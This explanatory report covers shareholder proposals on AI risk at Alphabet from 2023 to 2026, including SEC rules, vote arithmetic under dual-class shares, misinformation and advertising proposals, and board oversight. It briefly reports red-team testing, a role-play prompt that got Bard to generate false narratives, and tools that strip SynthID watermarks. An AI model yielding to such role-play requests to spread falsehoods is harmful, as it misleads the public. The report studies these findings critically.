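# Shareholder proposals on artificial intelligence risk at Alphabet, 2023–2026

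## How does a shareholder proposal reach a vote at Alphabet, and can one pass?

Like other publicly traded U.S. companies, Alphabet, which owns Google, holds an annual meeting where shareholders elect directors and vote on other business. A shareholder proposal is a request, often for a report or a change of policy, that an investor puts to a vote at this meeting. Between 2023 and 2026, investors used such proposals to question Alphabet about false information from generative artificial intelligence (AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video), the human rights effects of AI-driven advertising, the data Google uses to build its models, and which board committee is responsible for AI. The board opposed all of these proposals, and none passed.

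Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold more than half of the votes, so the defeats alone are a poor guide to what other investors thought.

### Filing a proposal

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, determines which shareholder proposals a company must print in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the meeting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), most proposals are recommendations about corporate governance or environmental and social issues that a company's operations raise.

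An investor needs only a small stake to file a proposal. The SEC's *Shareholder proposals* requires an investor to have held voting shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one, and to keep them until the meeting. Investors cannot pool their holdings to meet a threshold, though several who each qualify can file together behind one lead filer. Only shares that carry a vote on the proposal count, so someone who owns only Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares cannot file. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting, and its text, including the argument for it, may not exceed 500 words.

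Proponents word these proposals as requests because state law often treats a proposal that would bind the board as an improper subject for shareholders, while the SEC assumes that a recommendation is proper unless the company shows otherwise. A majority vote for one of the AI proposals would therefore have put pressure on Alphabet's board without obliging it to act.

The filing deadline is 120 days before the anniversary of the previous proxy statement. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives 25 December 2026 as the deadline for the 2027 meeting. The proponent must also offer dates to talk with the company between 10 and 30 days after filing. The investor can withdraw the proposal after these talks. Alphabet says it prioritizes direct engagement, but complains that some proponents keep their proposals on the ballot after the talks have made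 progress, apparently for the publicity. It also says it is less inclined to support proposals that are narrow, try to micromanage the company, or are repeatedly resubmitted after low votes.

### Leaving a proposal out, and the SEC's retreat

A company can omit a valid proposal only on one of the thirteen grounds in the rule. Several could plausibly apply to a request for a report on AI: the subject belongs to the company's ordinary business operations, the company has already substantially done what the proposal asks, or another proposal on the same ballot duplicates it. The company must send its reasons to the SEC and the proponent at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, and it has the burden of showing that the ground applies.

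Until late 2025, companies that wanted to omit a proposal usually asked SEC staff for a "no-action" response, an informal letter in which the staff indicated whether they would object. Thirteen shareholder proposals still reached Alphabet's ballot in 2023, and ten did in 2026.

The staff largely gave up this role on 17 November 2025. *SEC Staff Narrows Review of Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (Goldberg, Hooper and Kisner, 2025) reports that the staff decided not to respond substantively to most exclusion requests for the season from October 2025 to September 2026. The staff cited limited resources and time after a long government shutdown, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025). They continued to review only requests arguing that a proposal is improper under state law. A company could still get a letter of no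 objection on any other ground if it declared that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, and the staff would rely on that declaration alone.

That arrangement lasted less than a year. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped answering all exclusion requests until further notice, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). The statement also disclosed that no company had used the state-law exception during the season. In July, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins had called the 2026 season a "proof of concept" for settling these disputes without the staff, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Companies must still file the 80-day notice, but the staff no longer tell them before the ballot is printed if their reasons for excluding a proposal are inadequate.

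On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 altogether, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether the company must print a shareholder proposal. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds that the federal rule has discouraged states and companies from developing their own arrangements. No US state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Unless states or companies wrote new rules, management could decide whether to print a proposal.

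The rescission was still only a proposal when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce commented on it in its *Letter on Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation* (2026), dated 20 November 2026. Alphabet's 2026 meeting took place on 5 June, during the first and milder stage of the retreat. The company printed several proposals on AI that year even though the staff were no longer reviewing most exclusions.

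### From the proxy statement to the count

Alphabet prints each proposal exactly as the proponent wrote it, followed by the opposing statement, which is the board's argument for voting no. The company must send the proponent a copy of the opposing statement at least 30 days before filing the final document. The proponent can complain to the SEC staff if the statement contains materially false claims.

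Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement was dated 24 April, six weeks before the meeting. In the interval, proponents can answer the board in more than 500 words through an exempt solicitation, which is a letter filed with the SEC that urges other shareholders to vote a certain way without asking for authority to vote on their behalf. The SEC's September 2026 proposals would abolish these filings too.

The proponent or a representative must then present the proposal at the meeting. If neither appears and there is no good cause, the company may exclude all of the proponent's proposals for the next two calendar years. Alphabet reports the final count to the SEC on a Form 8-K within four business days after the meeting.

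To pass, a proposal needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting and entitled to vote on it. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. A "broker non-vote", which occurs when a broker has no instructions from the shares' owner and may not vote without them, does not affect the result. If a shareholder returns a signed proxy card without marking a choice, the proxy holders vote the shares as the board recommends.

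### Three classes of shares

The outcome depends mostly on who holds which shares. Class A shares trade on the stock market and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each and do not trade; insiders own nearly all of them. Class C shares trade but carry no vote. The figures below are calculated from Alphabet's share counts for 6 April 2026, the date that determined who could vote at that year's meeting.

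| Class | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Votes (millions) | Part of all shares | Part of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,824 | 1 | 5,824 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B | 836 | 10 | 8,358 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C | 5,456 | 0 | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Page held 27.4% of the voting power and Brin 25.3%, a combined 52.7%. If both vote against a proposal, it fails, however many other shareholders vote. BlackRock, the largest outside holder in Alphabet's ownership table, had 2.5%.

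### Estimating what other shareholders wanted

Alphabet does not publish voting results by share class, so the vote among investors other than the insiders has to be estimated. The usual method assumes that every Class B share voted with the board and subtracts those votes.

The 2026 proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation can serve as the worked case. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis that takes its totals from the company's Form 8-K of 11 June, puts the count at about 1,146 million votes for and 11,180 million against. Support as counted was:

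1,146 ÷ (1,146 + 11,180) = 9.3%

Taking the 8,358 million Class B votes off the "against" side leaves 2,822 million. Estimated outside support is then:

1,146 ÷ (1,146 + 2,822) = 28.9%

Published percentages for the same vote differ slightly because some include abstentions in the total. Including the roughly 44 million abstentions here leaves the first figure at 9.3% after rounding and lowers the second to 28.6%, which is the number *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives. With or without them, the second figure is about 29%, and the method doesn't support more precision than that.

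If the assumption is wrong, the 29% estimate is too high, so that analysis's label for the method, "conservative," is misleading. If some Class B holders did not vote, more of the votes against the proposal came from Class A, and outside support was lower than 29%. If some of them voted for the proposal, part of the 1,146 million votes was not outside support.

Directors and executive officers held 92.2% of Class B in April 2026, and the remaining 7.8% carried about 654 million votes. If none of the holders of that remainder voted, estimated outside support for the misinformation proposal would fall from 29% to about 25%. The 29% is therefore best read as an upper limit, and it is probably close to the true figure if the founders and other insiders voted as the board recommended. It also covers only the Class A votes cast. About three in ten Class A shares were not part of the count on this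 proposal, and Class C holders could not vote.

### The ceiling

Shareholders cast about 12,370 million votes on each shareholder proposal in 2026, counting abstentions. Excluding Class B votes leaves 4,013 million, or 32.4% of the total. A proposal that every Class B holder opposed and every other voter supported would therefore have lost by roughly two to one. Even if all Class A holders had voted, support could have reached only 41.1%.

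The proposal to give every Alphabet share an equal vote comes close to the ceiling of about 32% whenever it appears. It received 3,943 million votes, or 30.7%, in 2023, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and 31.1% in 2026, an estimated 96% of the outside vote. Outside investors most likely supported it almost unanimously, though slightly lower outside support and a few Class B votes in favour would produce the same count. Given this ceiling, a result of 9% or 12% for other proposals is considerably stronger than it looks.

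A proposal can pass at Alphabet only if Page or Brin supports it. Passing one in 2026 would have taken about 6,185 million votes. All the outside votes, plus those from Class B shares the founders do not own, come to about 4,890 million. Page's votes plus about 57% of the outside vote would have been enough, as would Brin's plus about 65%.

### Coming back the next year

Losing does not end the matter, since proponents can file again, but Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a subject that has done badly. The test applies when substantially the same subject has appeared in the company's proxy statement within the past five calendar years and the latest vote took place within the past three. The company may then leave the new proposal out if that latest vote was below:

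- 5% of the votes cast, if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the five years;
- 15%, if they have voted on it twice;
- 25%, if they have voted on it three or more times.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives the resubmission thresholds as 5% after one year and 15% after three, which does not match the text of the rule. The rule sets the threshold by how many times shareholders have voted on the subject, whoever proposed it, and the highest is 25%. The test excludes abstentions, as Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC* explains, so the percentage can differ slightly from the one that decides whether a proposal passes.

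These thresholds make no allowance for founders' votes, so they are hard to meet at Alphabet. On the 2026 figures, a proposal with all Class B votes against it needed about 16% of the outside vote to reach 5%, about 47% to reach 15%, and about 78% to reach 25%. Proposals on a subject can therefore win most of the outside vote three times and still leave the company with grounds to exclude the next one. The misinformation proposal's 9.3% would meet the 5% threshold for a subject's first vote, but neither of the higher ones.

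### The AI Principles

The board has often cited Google's AI Principles, the company's published commitments on developing and using AI, when arguing against the proposals. In its 2026 reply on misinformation, for example, it described Alphabet's governance as "grounded in our foundational AI Principles". The principles changed substantially during the years of these votes.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the first version in June 2018. It set seven objectives. AI applications should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy protections, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that accord with the other principles. A second list named four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

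- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced this text with a version under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. It now promises appropriate human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms so that the work serves users' goals, is socially responsible and conforms to generally accepted principles of human rights and international law. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives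 who announced the change, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in the field.

Both versions of the AI Principles mention international law and human rights. The 2018 version used them to define a class of technology that Google said it would not build. The 2025 version makes them a standard that Google's oversight is supposed to serve, and an outsider would find it much harder to tell when the company had broken that standard. The AI Principles contained explicit prohibitions when the board cited them in 2023 and 2024, but Google had removed those prohibitions by the time Alphabet published its 2025 and 2026 proxy statements.

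## What did investors ask about false information from AI, and how did the board answer?

In 2024 investors asked Alphabet for a yearly report on false information from its generative AI, including how well its safeguards worked. In 2026 they asked for an outside assessment of what more the company could do. The board answered both requests mainly by describing the safeguards it already had.

### The 2024 proposal

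The investment firm Arjuna Capital filed the proposal on behalf of shareholder Stephen Schewel. Co-filers included the nonprofit Open MIC and the campaign group Ekō. The three organizations made a similar request at Meta that spring, according to Open MIC's *Shareholders prepare to vote on handling of generative AI* (2024).

In Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024), the proponents asked the board to publish a report within a year of the meeting and to update it annually. They wanted it to cover:

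- the risks to the company's operations and finances, and to public welfare, from Alphabet's part in false information that generative AI creates, spreads or amplifies;
- the steps the company planned to take to remedy those harms;
- how it would measure whether the steps worked.

Much of the supporting evidence was about generative AI in general. The proponents pointed to the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Mexico and Russia, and to the consultancy Eurasia Group, which had ranked generative AI the world's third-highest political risk. They also cited university researchers who found companies' guardrails less sturdy than AI developers seemed to believe.

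The only error rate the proponents gave for a Google system was 27%, which they took from a New York Times article of November 2023. A study had found that rate of "hallucinations", or invented statements, in a system called Palm chat, the highest among the systems it tested. Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023, so the figure described an older system by the time shareholders voted in June 2024.

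The proponents' legal argument has held up better. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act has long protected online platforms from liability for what other people post on them, but the proponents cited legal experts who doubted that it would protect Alphabet from liability for false statements its own AI wrote.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Arjuna Capital's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), a letter to shareholders dated 3 May, tied two falls in Alphabet's market value to AI mistakes. In the first, a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first photographs of planets outside the solar system. Arjuna put the resulting loss at $100 billion and the fall in the share price at 11%, though the NPR report it cited gives 9%. A year later, in February 2024, Gemini produced historically inaccurate images, including racially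 diverse Nazis. Arjuna put the loss from this episode at $96 billion. Open MIC, writing four days after Arjuna, cited a Forbes report of a $90 billion selloff.

These falls suggest that investors react to embarrassing AI failures, at least for a while, but they are a poor measure of what false information costs Alphabet. Arjuna itself described Bard as a rushed response to ChatGPT, so part of the 2023 fall may have come from doubts that Google could keep up with OpenAI. Neither proponent told shareholders whether the share price had recovered.

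Arjuna also reported that two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had recommended against releasing Bard in March 2023. Arjuna cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign organization, which asked Bard to play a role and got it to produce false narratives on 78% of the topics it tried. That result shows how easily a user could misuse Bard, but not how often Bard misled people who asked ordinary questions.

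In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), Open MIC accepted that Alphabet had policies and tools to limit harm, but wanted the company to "show rather than tell," arguing that nobody outside could judge how well they worked without seeing the measurements behind them.

### No proposal in 2025, and a different request in 2026

The 2024 proposal received 17.6% of the votes, according to *Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment. That was enough to meet the resubmission threshold for a subject with one or two recent votes, but no proposal on AI misinformation appeared on the 2025 ballot. The reason is unclear. The proponents may not have filed again, they may have withdrawn a proposal after talks, or Alphabet may have left one out.

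Vancity Investment Management, a Vancouver firm, raised the subject again in a proposal supported by Open MIC, whose *AI and Misinformation* (2026) announced the filing on 24 February. Vancity asked the board to commission a third-party assessment of further steps against false information "on the platform" and to give shareholders a summary of the results. The board could choose to have the assessment cover new ways to detect and remove falsehoods, such as human review, algorithms or reports from whistleblowers.

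Vancity wanted an outsider to do this work, a requirement the 2024 proposal did not have. But it asked for only one assessment instead of annual reports, and it dropped the explicit request for measures of effectiveness. Its wording was also looser. The title refers to AI-generated misinformation, but the request applies to "false information" of any origin and does not specify which of Alphabet's platforms it covers.

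Vancity could cite more incidents than Arjuna could. In October 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, its platform for AI models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented serious criminal allegations against her. The model had also supplied links to nonexistent news articles. Blackburn has power over Google's business because she chairs a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection and technology.

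Vancity also listed lawsuits over AI falsehoods in Delaware, Washington DC, Minnesota and Brazil. A court had ordered damages in the Brazilian case by June 2025, according to the headline of the article Vancity cited. The Washington entry is doubtful. The proposal cites a report that Penske, the owner of Rolling Stone and Billboard, had sued over AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. In their later letter, Vancity and Open MIC instead cite an article about a conservative activist's suit, which the proposal had used for Delaware. So the four places probably represent three disputes about falsehoods.

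### What the error rates measure

The most prominent number in Vancity's proposal was a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information, that Gemini "spreads false claims" nearly 17% of the time. The title of the 2025 audit that Vancity cites gives a rate of 35% for AI models generally, so Gemini repeated falsehoods about half as often. The audit covered falsehoods in the news, and it doesn't show how often Gemini is wrong about recipes, directions or homework. NewsGuard also reported that Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, advanced false claims 100% of the time "when prompted to do so." Like the Bard role-play test, this measured how often the tool complied with requests for false content.

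The proposal attributes the first of these findings, the 17%, to Gemini. Open MIC instead attributed it to Google's AI search summaries in its February announcement and again after the vote in *Google's AI Misinformation Risk*.

*Preventing Material Risks from AI-generated Misinformation* (2026), a letter to shareholders from Vancity Investment Management and Open MIC, quotes a New York Times report on the accuracy of AI Overviews. The report covered an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found the summaries accurate about nine times in ten and calculated that this meant tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so a 10% error rate would produce about 57 million errors an hour if every search displayed an Overview. The true number is lower if some searches don't display one.

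The letter's main claim, that Gemini has an error rate "as high as 30%," rests on the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of factuality tests that Google DeepMind and Google Research maintain. In April 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led the ranking with an average score of 69%. Vancity and Open MIC treated the remaining 31% as the rate of false answers and asked Gemini to confirm it. Its output stated that 31.2% of its responses in the tests contained "false or incomplete information," but a chatbot's output about its own error rate adds no evidence for the figure. An incomplete answer may not be false, and an average over a set of test questions is not the error rate that users encounter.

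The letter cites a January 2026 Guardian investigation, which found that Google's AI Overviews had told pancreatic cancer patients to avoid fatty food. Experts said patients should do the opposite, and that following the advice could increase their risk of dying.

Vancity and Open MIC's letter appears on the website of ICCR, an investor coalition that presses companies on social issues. McRitchie (2026) reports in *Exempt Solicitations Move From Push to Pull* that ICCR began collecting such letters there after the SEC changed how investors could use EDGAR, its public filing database.

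### The board's two replies

Alphabet's opposing statements follow the same outline, and some sentences are nearly identical. The 2026 version is more specific in several places.

| Subject | 2024 reply | 2026 reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | Cites them, including the applications Google would not pursue | Cites them as a guide, with no mention of excluded applications |
| Content policies | Limits on what models generate; terms of service against misuse | The same |
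| Training and testing | Further training of models; internal and external attempts to provoke bad output | Adds more than 350 such "red-team" exercises in 2025 |
| Accuracy | A button in Gemini for checking an answer through Google Search | FACTS Leaderboard |
| Tracing AI content | Not covered | SynthID watermarks, the experimental Backstory tool, an industry standard for recording origins |
| Elections | Dedicated teams, voting information, disclosure rules for synthetic content in election ads | Not covered |
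| Outside evaluators | None named | Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode |
| Public reports | Risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act; report under the EU disinformation code | The same two, plus model documentation and a February 2026 progress report |

The change in the first row follows from Google's 2025 revision of the principles. The board probably dropped the elections passage because Vancity, unlike Arjuna, had not raised elections. The board had already cited SynthID, which embeds an invisible marker in AI-generated content, in its 2024 reply to the proposal on advertising.

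In 2024 the board wrote that training and testing served "to promote high-quality content." In 2026 it wrote that they help models produce factual information "when prompted to", which is a more exact and more limited claim.

### Do descriptions of safeguards show that they work?

In 2024 the board did not answer the third part of Arjuna's request. It described training methods, filters and policies, and wrote that learning from mistaken outputs improves Alphabet's models over time. It gave no figure for how often those mistakes occurred or how much any safeguard had reduced them. The EU reports may contain relevant evidence, but the board quoted no result from them in either year.

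The 2026 reply comes closer because it cites FACTS, a real measurement with public scores that allow comparison between companies. This answers part of the complaint that Alphabet only describes its intentions. But Alphabet left out its score, which was 69% and ranked first. The ranking would have helped its case, though the score would have raised the question of what the company was doing about the other 31%. Vancity and Open MIC were right to notice the omission. They also objected that Google grades itself on a test it runs, which is a reasonable concern about independence but does not make the scores wrong.

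Among the other additions, the number of red-team exercises shows how much testing took place, but not how many failures the testers found or whether Google fixed them. SynthID watermarks can help show where an image came from, but they can't be used to check whether a chatbot's answer is true. Vancity and Open MIC add that publicly available tools can defeat leading watermarks, including SynthID, 57% to 100% of the time.

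The outside evaluators are a better answer to the letter's charge that Alphabet relies "solely" on internal oversight, which is too strong given that three firms are named. But the board did not explain what the firms had tested or found, so shareholders could not tell whether any of them had examined false information.

The board said the assessment Vancity proposed was "unnecessary" and would bring shareholders no additional benefit. It did not argue that the assessment would cost too much or reveal secrets. Calling the assessment unnecessary assumes that the existing safeguards are adequate, which was the point in dispute. The board described those safeguards to shareholders, but it cited only one test of whether they work and did not give the result.

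The proponents could not settle the question either. Their rates of 27%, 17%, 10% and 31% came from different tests of different products between 2023 and 2026, so they don't show a trend. Yearly results from the same test would show whether Google's AI was becoming more accurate, and Arjuna's 2024 proposal was better designed to produce them than Vancity's proposal for a single assessment.

### The Munich ruling

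On 28 May 2026, eight days before the vote, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews. Open MIC later dated the decision to early June. The court had heard the case on 23 April, the day before Alphabet published its proxy statement, but neither the board's reply nor the proponents' letter mentions the case.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. In January someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview's answer was yes, and it described subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had mixed in information about unrelated companies, which none of the linked pages connected with the publishers. The first source it listed did not mention the publishers.

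The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. According to the publishers, a similar Overview still appeared on 10 February. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The text had changed by the time of the judgment.

Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German law requires search engines to act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they cannot check every page they link to and the web would be unusable without them. The court declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It reasoned that Google's AI had composed new statements in its own words and structure, that Google could compare those statements with the underlying pages, and that people can use the web without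 the summaries. It also refused Google the exemption that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's content.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that users' ability to check a statement does not remove liability for making it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them. That reasoning weakens any defence based on warnings or fact-checking buttons, such as the one the board described in 2024.

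Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. The theory resembles the proponents' argument about Section 230, since both depend on the AI's output being the company's own speech. The German court cannot settle the question under American law, and it left part of the question open under German law. The court suggested that Google's duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained.

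The order is a narrow interim injunction. It forbids specified claims about two companies, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awards no damages. The court rejected part of the publishers' request and ordered them to pay a fifth of the court costs. Open MIC presented the ruling as a sign that the judges agreed with Alphabet's dissenting investors. The ruling supports the investors' claim that AI errors create legal risk, but the court had no reason to consider how common such errors are.

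Google said on 12 June that it would appeal the German ruling (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) points out that Google did not explain how it distinguishes those errors from AI Overviews as a whole.

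## What did investors ask about human rights in AI-driven advertising and about board oversight of AI?

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian organization that presses companies on behalf of institutional investors, asked Alphabet in 2023, 2024 and 2025 for an independent study of how Google's AI-driven advertising affects human rights. It made much the same request each year, acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. In 2026 SHARE asked the board to make a committee formally responsible for AI. The investment firm Trillium had made the same request in 2024.

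### From one tracking system to the whole advertising business

SHARE first focused on a single technology, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC). Google planned to use FLoC in its Chrome browser to group people by their browsing habits, so that advertisers could target a group without following each person across websites. In 2022, SHARE and the health system CommonSpirit Health filed a proposal for a human rights impact assessment of FLoC. They met Alphabet three times and withdrew the proposal after Google replaced FLoC with another system, Topics API, according to SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025), a letter to shareholders dated 30 April 2025. To SHARE's knowledge, Google never carried out the assessment.

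In 2023 SHARE widened the request to cover all of Google's targeted advertising. Another proposal on that year's ballot asked Alphabet to disclose more about its algorithms, including how they target and deliver ads. Alphabet could have met this second request by describing its systems, whereas SHARE wanted an outsider to examine the systems' effects on people.

SHARE's 2024 and 2025 proposals were nearly identical. Each called for an independent third party to examine the "actual and potential human rights impacts" of Google's AI-driven targeting, and for Alphabet to publish the result by the following June. Alphabet could leave out confidential material and anything relevant to litigation. The 2024 text had shareholders "direct" the board to do this, while the 2025 text, printed in Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025), used the customary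 "request."

SHARE chose advertising because it brought in more than $264 billion in 2024, over three quarters of Alphabet's revenue. It also complained that Alphabet had announced more than 30 new advertising features and products in a single quarter without explaining how it had checked them for human rights risks. SHARE found Google's annual Ads Safety Report of little help because it didn't show which platforms had carried bad ads or whether any of those ads had led to discrimination.

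The talks that preceded the 2022 withdrawal did not resume. SHARE says Alphabet refused to meet about the proposal in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024, more than 30 institutional investors managing over $1.5 trillion joined SHARE in a letter asking for the assessment. Alphabet replied that it was "unable to accommodate" a meeting. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it prioritizes direct engagement with proponents.

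SHARE put support among Class A shareholders at 47.3% in 2023 and 48.1% in 2024, though both figures must be estimates. For 2025, PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices at Alphabet* gives support as 14.29% of all votes. Based on the 2026 share counts, that would be roughly 44% of outside shareholders' votes, so the proposal seems to have kept most of its support. But this was the third vote on the subject, and the result was below the 25% resubmission threshold, which would have let Alphabet exclude a fourth proposal. This may be one reason SHARE changed its subject in 2026.

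### How automated targeting can discriminate

The simplest way ads can discriminate is through the advertiser's own choices. A landlord who hides an ad from certain ZIP codes can keep it from people of a particular race without mentioning race, because many neighborhoods are segregated.

The advertising system can also produce unequal results when the advertiser sets no such limits. It predicts which users are likely to respond and shows the ad to them more often. If most clicks on past ads for engineering jobs came from men, the system may show new ones mainly to men, even though nobody at Google or the employer asked for that. Detecting this requires data on who saw each ad, which outsiders mostly don't have.

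SHARE asserts in its proposals that targeting can worsen discrimination but does not explain how. Its 2025 letter is more specific, citing a 2022 article from the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies that drew on a 2013 study by computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. She found that searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record. The study is good evidence that Google's ad delivery could disadvantage a racial group, but it was more than a decade old by the 2025 vote and does not cover any of the products SHARE wanted examined.

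The letter's recent examples are of advertising that broke Google's own rules. Wired reported in February 2025 that Display & Video 360, a Google marketing platform, let companies target devices using lists of people believed to have chronic illnesses or financial trouble. Google's public policies ostensibly ban such categories. The Financial Times reported in August 2024 that Google had aimed ads at YouTube users aged 13 to 17, against its own policy. Google opened an internal investigation and the campaign ended.

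The two reports show that Google's written rules had not reliably controlled what happened on its platforms, though neither shows an algorithm discriminating by itself. The board's main argument against an assessment relied on those rules.

### The face recognition precedent

Google had already released a summary of a human rights assessment in 2019, for its celebrity recognition tool, which identifies famous people in images. BSR, an organization that advises companies on social responsibility, conducted the assessment. SHARE argued in both years that an advertising system affecting billions of people "deserves the same due diligence."

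The precedent shows that Google could commission an outside study and publish findings from it. It is weaker evidence that the study SHARE wanted was practical, because face recognition for celebrities is one narrow product, while Google's advertising covers Search, YouTube and a network of other websites.

SHARE's examples from other companies have a similar limit, since none is an assessment of a whole advertising business. Microsoft published an assessment in June 2023 after shareholders asked for one, but according to its title, it covers only cloud and AI products licensed to US law enforcement agencies. Meta's assessments included separate studies of Myanmar and the Philippines. Twitch, which Amazon owns, studied its own streaming platform. Alphabet could still have started with a single product, such as Performance Max, its AI-powered system for running ad campaigns.

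### The board's defense of its advertising rules

In both years, the board argued that existing policies and oversight already dealt with the concerns, not that the assessment would be too large or too expensive.

Alphabet's most concrete evidence was its limits on advertisers. In the US and Canada, employers, landlords and lenders may not target or exclude people by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. Alphabet added in its 2024 reply that it had developed these rules with the US Department of Housing and Urban Development and had extended them to consumer finance that year. Google also prohibited personalized advertising based on race, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, national origin or disability. It barred advertisers from using its generative AI tools for elections or for sensitive areas such as finance, employment and housing.

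These measures do protect against discrimination by advertisers, and SHARE's proposals do not mention them. But the limits on housing, job and credit ads apply in only two countries, and they govern what the advertiser may select. The board did not explain what Google does when its own delivery system shows a job ad mostly to men, a question that a study of outcomes could have answered.

The 2025 reply was shorter. It still mentioned the limits on housing, job and credit ads, but it no longer listed the sensitive categories or mentioned the restrictions on generative AI tools. Those policies may well have continued, but shareholders had less detail for judging the board's claim that its policies were enough.

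### From "contravenes" to "align with"

In 2024, the board replied to SHARE by quoting the AI Principles' pledge not to build technologies whose purpose "contravenes" human rights law. Google then dropped that pledge, and the board's 2025 reply instead repeated the promise in the revised principles to use oversight and due diligence to "align with" such law.

The old pledge was firmer, but it was a poor answer to SHARE because it excluded technologies by their purpose, and the purpose of an advertising system is to sell things. A system that kept housing ads from Black users as a side effect of predicting clicks would not have violated the pledge.

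The newer wording is closer to the proposal's subject because due diligence can address unintended effects. But by citing its due diligence, the board raised the question SHARE had been asking about what that due diligence had found.

SHARE could have made better use of the change. Its April 2025 letter quotes the "contravenes" pledge as a current commitment, almost three months after Google deleted it. Several pages later, the letter criticizes Google for removing another passage from the same list.

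### Two attempts to write AI into the charter

In 2024, Trillium and its co-filers, including two communities of Benedictine sisters, asked for an addition to the charter of the board's Audit and Compliance Committee. The addition would have made the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and for "ensuring management's comprehensive and complete implementation of its AI Principles."

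Trillium argued that Google had become less cautious. It cited an August 2023 New York Times report on a project testing generative AI on at least 21 kinds of task, including life advice, and a columnist who described Bard's connection to users' Gmail and Drive accounts as "a mess." Trillium said it could not tell how the board settled conflicts between the AI Principles and Alphabet's financial goals. The reports it cited give reasons to worry about Google's products, but they contain little about whether the directors had been paying attention.

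The board replied that the committee already received regular reports on AI and that AI fell within the charter's broad risk categories. It added that including or omitting a subject "does not indicate the degree of time or attention" the committee gives it.

Six pages later, however, in its reply to SHARE's advertising proposal, the board cited as evidence of effective oversight that responsibility for human rights was "specifically codified in the Audit Committee Charter." By that reasoning, naming AI in a charter would also have had some value.

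SHARE's 2026 proposal asked Alphabet to give its Audit Committee formal oversight of responsible AI development and of AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would have reviewed AI strategy, regulatory risk and the implementation of Alphabet's AI policies, and discussed significant matters with the full board. SHARE named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had assigned AI oversight to at least one board committee. SHARE's strongest new argument was that Alphabet had removed human rights from its committee charters in October 2025.

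### Did the board remove human rights?

The earlier charter covered Alphabet's "major risk exposures," including "civil and human rights," as quoted in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023). SHARE dates that wording to 2020. The date is plausible because a shareholder proposal published by NEI Investments (2019) describes the committee as overseeing data privacy and criticizes a "patchwork" that could not deal with human rights as a whole.

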